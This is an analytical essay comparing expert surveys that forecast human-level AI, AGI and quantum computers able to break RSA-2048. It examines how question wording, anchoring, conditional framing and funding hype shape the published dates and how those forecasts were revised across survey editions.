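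The method fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. With a limit at odds of roughly 1 to 10, the result resembled the ordinary average. The ordinary average therefore behaves roughly as if nobody had given a chance below about 10% or above about 90%.

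Whether to combine HLMI and FAOL is a harder decision than which average to use, and it matters more. Adamczewski's main argument for combining them is that a single figure would stop people from choosing whichever date suits them. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both.

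One objection is that respondents may have had different events in mind, which would make 2073 a blend of forecasts about two different things. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ substantially, and that anyone who rejects blending on principle should separate those too. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how much weight each question should get. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that both questions would count equally. If each original answer had counted once, the date would have been earlier, because the HLMI group was more than twice as large.

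Some evidence supports the 2047 date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it, and projected the rest at the same pace. A person who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The support is only modest, because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is far easier than doing so in every task.

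The safest way to report the survey is to quote both dates with their wording, or to follow Adamczewski's suggestion and give two points on the combined curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those two points should still come with the spread of individual answers, because for 2048 a quarter of the individual curves in the combined pool are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%.

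People cite some other polls of AI researchers in arguments about timelines, although these polls produce no dates. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report for which it had polled 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, but someone who holds that view may still expect a new idea to lead to AGI within 15 years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could favor this whether they expect AGI within a few years or only after several decades.

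### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, runs LEAP by sending new questions about once a month to a standing panel, rather than finding new respondents for each round. The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and reports each group separately. ESPAI has no such comparison group. If LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, readers can see that the answer depends on whether they trust knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting.

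The Wave 8 panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AGI question concerned a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

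These thresholds are more definite than HLMI's "every task," but people could still argue about whether a given system had met them. The institute therefore asked whether more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, which a future poll of the panel could settle. This means respondents have to predict other people's opinions as well as progress in AI. Panelists might take years to agree about a system that already met the definition, and by 2060 most of the panel will have been replaced. A footnote in the same post makes the threshold less clear because it describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

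The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are close, but this doesn't show that the two surveys agree. The 2050 figure is not LEAP's 50% date, and the two surveys define their targets differently. LEAP's AGI does not have to do any physical work and may cost several times as much as a person, so on those counts it should arrive well before HLMI. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, when AI systems were much stronger. A later date for a mostly easier target suggests a more cautious panel, the extra delay before a majority agrees, or the different way of pooling.

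### What the "if so" does to the date

The LEAP year is conditional on agreement before 2100. To get the plain chance by any earlier year, one multiplies:

P(agreement by *t*) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by *t*, given agreement before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. By the same arithmetic the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

The LEAP experts' 2050 date for AGI, as they define it, assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they see a one-in-five chance that it won't. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so if the probability rises in a straight line between those years, the overall chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% in 2057 or 2058.

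These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. For example, three experts might give 95%, 80% and 50% for agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, 30%, 90% and 50% for agreement by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives about 29%, 72% and 25% for agreement by 2050, with a median of 29%. We would need the individual answers to know how far the real panel departs from the simple product.

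ESPAI's respondents assume that science suffers no major disruption when they forecast HLMI, but they can still say it is centuries away. The LEAP year covers only futures in which agreement comes by 2100, so it is bound to look earlier than an unconditional date from the same people.

In Wave 8, panelists also answered a question closer to transformative AI. They estimated where AI would stand in 2040 on a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together amount to a 35% chance of an effect at least as great as agriculture's by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the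 gap may arise because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. Still, some experts apparently expect AI to transform society before most of their colleagues would agree that AGI exists.

### The three surveys side by side

The closest common measure is the chance of the event within about ten years of the survey. In the 2025 GRI survey, it was 28 to 49% for a CRQC. In the 2023 ESPAI, it was 18% for HLMI among respondents who got the fixed-years question. In LEAP, it was below 20% for AGI, since the estimate doesn't reach 20% until 2039. Taken at face value, quantum experts consider a CRQC much closer than AI experts consider HLMI or AGI, although the LEAP figure comes from medians and the other two are means.

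| | GRI survey, 2025 edition | ESPAI, 2023 | LEAP, Wave 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 26 quantum experts | 2,778 AI authors (1,714 on HLMI, 774 on FAOL) | AI experts, with superforecasters and the public as separate groups |
| Recruitment | Invitations to earlier respondents and prominent researchers | Invitations to recent authors at six venues | Standing panel, questioned about once a month |
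| Question form | Fixed years, with seven likelihood bands | Half fixed years, half fixed probabilities; three points per person | Probability before 2100, then the year if it happens |
| Pooling method | Mean of the lowest and of the highest values in the chosen bands | Gamma curve for each person, then the mean of the curves | Median of each answer |
| Headline | 28–49% chance of a CRQC within ten years | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116 | 80% chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100; median year 2050 if so |

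## What changes when the question is worded differently

Some of the difference between the dates from ESPAI, LEAP and the GRI survey may come from how the questions are worded rather than from what the experts believe. AI Impacts can measure the effect of wording within its own survey, ESPAI, because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question.

### Every task or every occupation

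The widest gap is between the people who answer the HLMI question, about every task, and those who answer the FAOL question, about every occupation. These are the years in which the pooled forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The direction of the gap is more surprising than its size. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee. On that reading, achieving HLMI would also mean achieving FAOL, so HLMI can't be more likely than FAOL by any given year. But the pooled answers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and only a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051. Each person answered only one of the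 two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts' other comparison is cleaner because the event stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached 50% at 17 years, or about 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight. According to the former employee's post, the difference was about 20 years in each of the three surveys, and there was a similar one for FAOL.

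This gap appears in the raw 2023 answers, so curve fitting did not create it. Among people asked to name years, the median answer was 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those asked to name probabilities, the median answer was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

Grace and colleagues write in their preprint that they do not know whether either form is more accurate than the other. Giving the two equal weight is sensible given that uncertainty, but the combined estimate is accurate only if their errors happen to cancel. Surveying more people would not help, because the sampling error is already tiny compared with the effect of the choice of form, which changes the median respondent's answer at 20 years by 20 points.

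The effect may not carry over to every topic. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, randomly giving each person either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two forms (*p* = 0.88). But the AI researchers' raw answers did differ for distant dates. With fixed dates, their median probability for 2100 was 70%, while with fixed probabilities, their median year for a 90% chance was 2100. Dreksler and colleagues note that people given fixed probabilities could not answer "never," which may have made their dates too early. The result is a reason not to treat ESPAI's factor of two as a general rule, but it does not overturn the gap, which has appeared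 in ESPAI three times.

### Why the answers move

Random assignment shows that the HLMI and FAOL questionnaires produce different answers, but it does not show which part of them causes the difference. They differ in the key noun, the assumption about disruption and the questions asked just before the main one. The proposed explanations fall into three groups.

Perhaps respondents are right to give different dates because the questions describe different events. Only the HLMI question comes with the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so people who expect a catastrophe should give later dates for FAOL. The size of the gap makes it possible to work out how likely that catastrophe would have to be. Suppose that the two events are otherwise identical and that a disruption would rule them out completely. Around 2050, the forecasts would then have to satisfy

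0.20 = 0.50 × P(no disruption)

which puts the chance of avoiding a disruption at 40%. The FAOL group would have to expect, on average, a 60% chance that something stops AI research by mid-century, and more than that if a disruption would only slow it down. The former employee thinks that nuclear war, climate catastrophe or a pandemic much worse than COVID is not that likely on such a timescale, and doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the clause to matter. A successful campaign to halt AI development might also count as a disruption, but the gap was there in 2016, before the activist group PauseAI existed.

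Survey answers cast doubt on Grace and colleagues' suggestion that some people counted physical work only under occupations. If they did, people who answered the FAOL question should expect manual jobs to be automated last. But when they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sports (39). Of these, only healthcare depends heavily on skilled manual work. The task list also included folding laundry and wiring a house, so many people in the HLMI group had a reminder that tasks can be physical.

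The idea that people read FAOL as requiring adoption is harder to check. It would mean they expect employers to keep hiring humans for some 70 years after machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

A second group of explanations concerns which obstacles respondents think of. The FAOL group had just estimated dates for whole occupations, while the HLMI group, according to the former employee, had just seen four of the narrower tasks. In the pooled forecasts, surgeons and AI researchers come later than any of those tasks. Respondents who have just thought about surgery may therefore imagine "everything" as harder to automate than those who have just thought about laundry. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of broad responsibilities that nobody would call a task, such as running a company. The 49 answers in the management category are consistent with this.

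If examples matter this much, people in the HLMI group who were assigned harder tasks should also give later HLMI dates. The former employee proposes this test, and anyone can run it, because AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random and has published the anonymized answers. It would also help to ask the same people both questions, since respondents who see two different events would keep their dates apart, while the rest would probably move theirs closer together.

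The remaining explanation is that most respondents have no settled forecast and form one on the spot from cues in the question. If so, their answers should change with the form of the question even when the event stays the same, and the comparison of years and probabilities shows that they do. Neither different events nor different obstacles can explain that result. The explanation is also plausible because Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. If this explanation is right, the form of the question should affect those respondents' answers less than everyone else's, which the public data could also show.

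Improvised answers would also explain another oddity in the 2023 results. The pooled forecast put HLMI 24 years away but gave 27 years for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Taken together, these forecasts imply that machines will be able to do every task three years before they can solve such a problem. This is weak evidence of improvisation, because most people asked about HLMI never saw the mathematics question, and because such problems are arguably beyond human workers too.

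The most likely explanation combines the last two. Improvisation is enough to explain why one form of question doubles the estimated time to HLMI. But respondents put FAOL almost four times as far away as HLMI, so what they picture when they read "task" and "occupation" probably contributes too. The former employee's best guess is also about what people imagine a task to be.

Grace and colleagues write that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording shifts the answers a great deal, even the pooled answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. AI Impacts deserves credit for exposing this problem. Its *FAQ* explains that the group kept every version of its questions because early rounds had shown how sensitive the answers were to wording. It also had test respondents think aloud as they answered. For the same reason, the group is wary of comparisons with other people's surveys.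 Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of a 2019 survey by other researchers as not directly comparable, since they had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

### Anchoring: what researchers have tested and what is only plausible

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move toward a number people have already seen, even if it has little to do with the answer. It is one way a question could shape an improvised forecast.

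In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college-educated members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered in percent gave a median of 5%. Others filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025) calculates in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues cite a gap of similar size for the risk from AI alone.

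The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the effect is anchoring. It also concerned very small probabilities, where answers can vary by a factor of a million, while a forecast of 30% can only about triple. The respondents were not experts. One of the institute's employees, replying in a personal capacity to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was probably smaller among experts, who mostly had views already, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, though the ESPAI results suggest that many AI researchers have no firm view on timelines.

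For timeline surveys themselves, anchoring has three plausible sources.

The numbers in a question may affect the answers. ESPAI respondents who get the fixed-probabilities form name the years by which they think the probability will reach 10, 50 and 90%. Having to name a year for 90% may lead people to assume the machine will arrive and consider only when, which would make their forecasts earlier. But this form differs from the fixed-years form in more than its numbers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate anchoring. A clean test would keep the form and change only the numbers, for instance by asking one group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 50 and 100.

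The GRI survey's likelihood bands may also influence its results. A person with no firm view may take the middle option, "about 50%," to be the normal answer and place themselves a little above or below it. Economists have found similar effects in surveys about inflation. Shifting the range of the answer options moved people's average forecast from just below zero to about 8%, and doubling the width of the scale roughly doubled the uncertainty they expressed. Quantum specialists know far more about their subject than most consumers know about inflation, so the effect on them could be much smaller. In 2024, 12 of the specialists volunteered exact percentages, but they had seen the bands too, so their figures don't establish how large the effect is.

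Respondents may also know the last published result. Many GRI respondents take part year after year, and AI Impacts' invitations link to its earlier surveys. If respondents move toward that result, it is hard to tell whether this is bias, because a pooled forecast by their colleagues is evidence and moving toward it may be reasonable. The research on whether people's estimates are swayed by numbers they merely happen to see is also shaky. According to a reader's comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an online discussion, a 2008 paper reported such effects, but a much larger repeat of one of its studies found none. A survey could measure the influence of published figures by showing the previous result to a random half of its panel.

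### The three futures in LEAP

A dispute about LEAP shows that wording can also mislead the people who report the results. In the first wave in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

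The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, with a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability, and gave the example of an Icelandic volcano that someone thinks has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050. If asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, that person should give an answer close to 0 or 100% rather than 51%, because the volcanologists will know.

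The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. If *p* is an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of panelists who would say "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share who would say so if it did not, the share to expect is

*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, *s* is about 36%. The share equals the probability for every value of *p* only if the panel is never wrong. The first report could therefore have been misleading, because an expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% for *s* would have had a *p* of only (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%.

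The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. The institute penalizes the square of the error, so the expert in the first example should say 36%. If it penalized the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier of the two outcomes. As titotal says, hardly anyone will work this out in the middle of a long survey, especially when the question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of vote shares and plain probabilities, in unknown proportions.

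The institute changed the text after this criticism. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey, now describes the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defends the design. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' votes, so the forecasts can be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute added that someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. He also pointed out that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings had other support.

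Those are good reasons to include a question that can be scored, but not to leave out the simpler one. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, alongside the question about the panel. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of the problem, because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree, not the share who will.

Bouchard's original complaint was about anchoring. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists had no option for anything slower, and Bouchard argued that calling this much progress "slow" could raise their expectations. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Murphy added that some panelists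 had told the institute that the slow scenario had already come true.

Bouchard is right that answers to a single version cannot show whether the scenarios shifted people's views. That requires a second version, and Murphy said that LEAP was running such tests. The claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious now looks weaker, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete programming tasks of about three hours with 80% success on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR.

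### One wording since 2019

Mosca and Piani have never randomized the wording of the GRI survey. Its answers could be quite stable from year to year and still depend on the wording, because a constant wording effect would shift every edition by the same amount. Comparing editions therefore can't show how much different wording would change the answers.

The GRI question is precise enough that rewording it is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one between HLMI and FAOL, but the answer format could still matter. GRI respondents give probabilities only for fixed years, the format that produces later dates in ESPAI. Nobody knows whether quantum experts react the same way, but if they do, they would give an earlier date when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than the 10 to 15 years implied by their 2025 answers.

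Randomly giving each half of the panel a different question format would reveal little. With 13 people in each half, the standard error of the difference between the two upper ten-year averages would be about 14 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. It would be better for the same people to answer in both formats, some months apart, so that differences of opinion between experts cancel out. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this design in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, where 1,147 people recruited online answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, in the opposite format the second time. A panel that already meets once a year and has many returning members could do the same with little extra work.

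## How the forecasts have changed from survey to survey

Experts who answer the same question year after year should change their answers as they learn more. The GRI survey has asked about RSA-2048 seven times, ESPAI has asked about HLMI three times, and LEAP has repeated one of its questions after nine months. The pattern of these revisions is evidence about the forecasters, even before the machines exist.

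### What a revision can reveal

Suppose a forecaster gives a CRQC a 30% chance by the end of 2035 but already expects to be saying 40% next year. The forecaster must then have reasons for 40% today, and should say 40% today. If *p*₁ is today's probability for a fixed event and *p*₂ is next year's, a well-calibrated forecaster satisfies

*p*₁ = E[*p*₂]

where E is the average over all the news that might arrive in between. The news will move the forecast, but nobody should be able to tell in advance which way. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly, going only part of the way each time. Rises that keep turning into falls suggest overreaction.

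"Within ten years" meant by 2034 in a 2024 survey and by 2035 in a 2025 survey. The extra year raises the probability even if the experts have learned nothing new. Comparing two surveys therefore requires converting their forecasts to the same calendar date.

The continued absence of a CRQC should also affect forecasts. Suppose an expert thinks a CRQC has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened before. In 2025 this expert gives it a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, of arriving by 2035. If there is still no machine in 2030, only five years remain and the chance falls to 18.5%. This drop is consistent with the rule, because in 2025 the expert also saw an 18.5% chance that the machine would exist by 2030, and the weighted average of the two outcomes, 0.185 × 1 + 0.815 × 0.185, is again about 34%. Every survey so far comes from a year without a machine, so forecasts for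 a fixed date should drift down slightly unless encouraging news offsets the drift.

Pooled forecasts are harder to judge than individual ones because, if each expert knows something the others don't, the average can move in the same direction for several years as that knowledge spreads, even though every expert responds correctly to what they learn.

### Four quantum surveys, one date

The upper ten-year figure in the GRI survey rose from 34% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. But the first figure is for 2034 and the second for 2035. The 2024 respondents also answered for 15 years ahead, or 2039, and their upper average for that year was 62.3%. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two horizons, their upper figure for 2035 was

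34.4 + (1/5) × (62.3 − 34.4) = 40.0%

The upper figure for 2035 therefore rose by about 9 points, not 15, and the lower figure rose by about 5, from 23% to 28%. Even these numbers may overstate the change, because the two reports came out 15 months apart. If the answers were also collected 15 months apart, the upper figure rose by less than 8 points.

The same calculation works for two earlier editions, because Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) and its 2023 successor also list how many people chose each answer. The last column shows the number of years until the upper and lower averages reach 50%.

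| Edition | Chance within ten years | Chance by 2035 | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10–27% | 23–44% | 14–18 |
| 2023 | 17–31% | 23–40% | 14–19 |
| 2024 | 19–34% | 23–40% | 13–18 |
| 2025 | 28–49% | 28–49% | 10–15 |

Opinion about 2035 hardly changed until the 2025 edition, although the ten-year figures seem to show a threat that comes closer every year, and their publishers have presented them that way. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (2024), the upper ten-year figure is "up from 27% in 2022," and in their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), it is "up from 31% in 2023." But each survey's ten-year window ends a year later than the last, which by itself would have raised the 27% to about 33% and the 31% to about 35%. The panels actually gave 31% and 34%. For a fixed date, then, the upper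 figure fell slightly both times, while the lower one rose once and fell once, by 2 or 3 points.

According to Ivezic's commentary on the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani note that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s. In 2019, half of the respondents considered a CRQC likely by 2035, but in 2025 only six of 26 chose "likely" or a higher band for that year. The 2025 edition has the highest ten-year figure in the series but does not appear to have the highest forecast for 2035.

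Over the whole series, forecasts for the mid-2030s fell after 2021, stayed flat and then partly recovered. There are too few changes to show whether their direction was predictable, and some of the movement is noise because the panels are small.

### The people who answered every time

Mosca and Piani plotted forecasts by calendar date for the full panel, for everyone who had taken part since 2022, and for the fourteen people who answered all six surveys from 2019 to 2024. Forecasts for a given date were "roughly compatible" from survey to survey in the full panel, and more so among regular participants. Mosca and Piani take this as a sign that the experts see steady progress.

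The regular respondents' consistency is reassuring, but it may have other explanations than stable views. People who answer every year may remember what they said before and stick to it. The bands are also too wide to show some changes of mind, since someone can go from 35% to 65% and stay in the middle one. Six people have left the group since 2022, and they may have been the ones whose views had changed.

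Some respondents' comments show habits that can't be seen in the averages. In the Global Risk Institute's 2023 survey, one regular respondent said they had given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, knowing that this pushes the projected date back each time. "This is intentional," they added. Their answers are much like those of the imaginary expert with the 4% yearly chance.

The respondent who would not go above 50% in 2024, and who expected the question to be settled within 20 to 25 years, seems to have shifted the date less deliberately. A nearly identical comment in the Global Risk Institute's 2022 survey, presumably by the same person, gave only 20 years. The expected date therefore moved from 2042 to between 2044 and 2049.

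Some respondents explained why they changed their forecasts. One regular respondent became more pessimistic in 2023 because they expected the leading type of superconducting qubit to stop scaling soon. The physicist Frank Wilhelm-Mauch wrote that the field was slightly behind schedule because it had not yet broken even, meaning that error-corrected qubits still did no better than the physical qubits they were made from.

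### A sudden move in the AI forecasts

AI Impacts reports ESPAI's pooled forecasts as calendar years, so they need no conversion. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Research in those six years included the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold. In the next survey, about 16 months later, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

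The forecast date for HLMI barely changed up to 2022, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 38. This is about what should happen if AI advances as fast as researchers expected, but it would also happen if they had some mid-century date in mind and paid no attention to the news.

The forecast date for FAOL moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, in the 2023 survey. It is hard to think of any discovery about AI that would push FAOL back 28 years while bringing HLMI, a nearly equivalent event, a year closer.

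The FAOL date moved so far mostly because the curve is so flat. In 2023 the average FAOL curve passed 50% early in the 22nd century but did not reach 80% until 2843. If it rose evenly between those points, the 48-year change in the date would correspond to only 2 percentage points. The curve is probably steeper than that at first, so the real revision was larger, but a modest change of opinion can still move the FAOL date by decades. The HLMI curve is steeper, rising from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110. Assuming an even rise here too, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI at least a 56% chance by 2060, up from 50% the year before. A rise of 6 points or somewhat more sounds much smaller than a 13-year change in the date, and it is similar in size to the latest change in the quantum forecast for 2035.

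Because LEAP surveys a standing panel, its results can show whether individual respondents changed their minds, which ESPAI's can't. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel where AI would stand in 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
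|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A fifth of a level is a small change on a scale that puts the credit card at level 7 and electricity at level 8. But the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

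Individual answers changed much more than the averages. About 15% of the 264 respondents raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some may have interpreted it differently, but many had probably forgotten their first answer and gave a different one the second time. If the individual changes are normally distributed, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels and a standard error of about 0.05 for the average change. The overall rise is therefore probably real, though it is small compared with the fluctuations in individual answers.

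The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and halved the gap between the two groups. One revision isn't enough to tell whether they could have predicted this change, but if they keep moving toward the experts each time the institute repeats the question, they will have been reacting too slowly.

### Do forecasts follow excitement and money?

In the popular "hype cycle" account, expectations for a new technology soar, collapse and later recover. If expert forecasts follow this cycle, experts should predict earlier dates when investors and the press are excited and later dates when funding falls, regardless of technical progress.

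Mosca and Piani have partly endorsed this account of their survey. In the 2022 edition, they wrote that the 2021 answers might have been "extra optimistic," in line with respondents' funding expectations at the time. A year later, they thought worries about funding had probably influenced the estimates. According to Ivezic, the 2025 edition attributes the dip of 2022 and 2023 to a reassessment after the pandemic, when venture capital had tightened and some research programs had paused.

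The investment figures fit this story fairly well. Venture investment in quantum start-ups grew very quickly in 2020 and 2021, rose only about 1% to $2.35 billion in 2022, and fell substantially in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 44% of respondents expected funding to grow, the first time they were a minority since Mosca and Piani began asking about funding in 2020. In 2025, when the forecast for 2035 rose, quantum start-ups raised an estimated $12.6 billion, according to Allianz's *Cracking finance*. That is more than five times the 2022 figure, although the two estimates may not cover the same companies. PitchBook's *Bit by Qubit* (2026) shows money moving into more mature firms, with late-stage "venture growth" deals rising from roughly 1% of deal value in 2024 to 30.4% in 2025.

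The 2023 fall in investment is the most informative part of this record because it had causes outside quantum research. The consulting firm McKinsey attributed it partly to investors moving into generative AI. The physicist Alexandre Blais told the 2024 survey that start-ups were struggling to raise capital because of the sudden interest in that field, not because a "quantum winter" had begun. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the upper figure for 2035 fell by about 4 points and the lower one stayed the same, whereas both should have fallen sharply if quantum forecasts simply followed funding. In 2024 the experts were more hopeful about funding again, but their forecast for 2035 did not change. Governments had kept spending, which may have softened the effect.

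Forecasts can reasonably follow funding, because a CRQC is expensive to build and less money means a later machine. In 2022, about a third of the respondents who gave an opinion thought the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and related problems would delay a CRQC by a year or more. On that year's upper curve, a one-year delay lowers the chance of a CRQC by a given date by about 5.5 percentage points. The 4-point fall in the next edition is smaller, so a delay could account for it without any change in mood.

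We can also test whether the forecasts move too much. The probability of a CRQC by 2035 will eventually be either 0 or 100%. If a calibrated forecaster starts at 44%, the squares of all the revisions along the way should add up, on average, to 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.25. The total will be higher for forecasters who change their minds with every fashion. Between 2022 and 2025, the upper figure for 2035 changed by about −4, 0 and +9 points, and the squares of those changes add up to only 0.01. The test therefore gives no sign of overreaction since 2022, but it can't rule out some effect of mood, because an average moves less than the forecasts behind it and most of the decisive news may come later. The larger fall before 2022 fits the hype account better.

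The 2025 rise also has good technical explanations. The experts cited Google's Willow chip and lower estimates of the hardware an attack would need. But successful experiments also attract investment, which pays for more experiments. Because funding and experimental progress increased together, the survey can't show which raised the forecasts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, between two rounds of ESPAI. These releases probably caused much of the 13-year shift in the 2023 AI forecasts, but they both provided new evidence about AI and generated excitement, so here too it is hard to separate the two effects.

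More enthusiastic people joining the field because of ChatGPT can't account for much of the change in the forecasts. The 2023 respondents had qualified with papers published in 2022, and they had written nearly all of those before ChatGPT came out. The venues added in 2023 didn't make much difference either.

Excitement may explain the change in forecasts, because much of what ChatGPT revealed to the public was not new to researchers. They had been able to try GPT-3 since 2020, and ChatGPT was an improved descendant of it with a convenient chat interface. A well-informed specialist should have learned less from the release than a newspaper reader did. GPT-4 was a greater technical advance, but many ESPAI respondents probably had no settled view, so they would be easily swayed by whatever everyone was talking about.

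Grace and colleagues compared 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that the expected dates moved earlier by an average of just one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, the dates for these concrete tasks should have moved more. They had less room to move, since most of the tasks were already expected much sooner than HLMI. Still, the 13-year shift looks more like a change in researchers' general impression of AI than a reassessment of what it would soon be able to do, though that impression may have been right.

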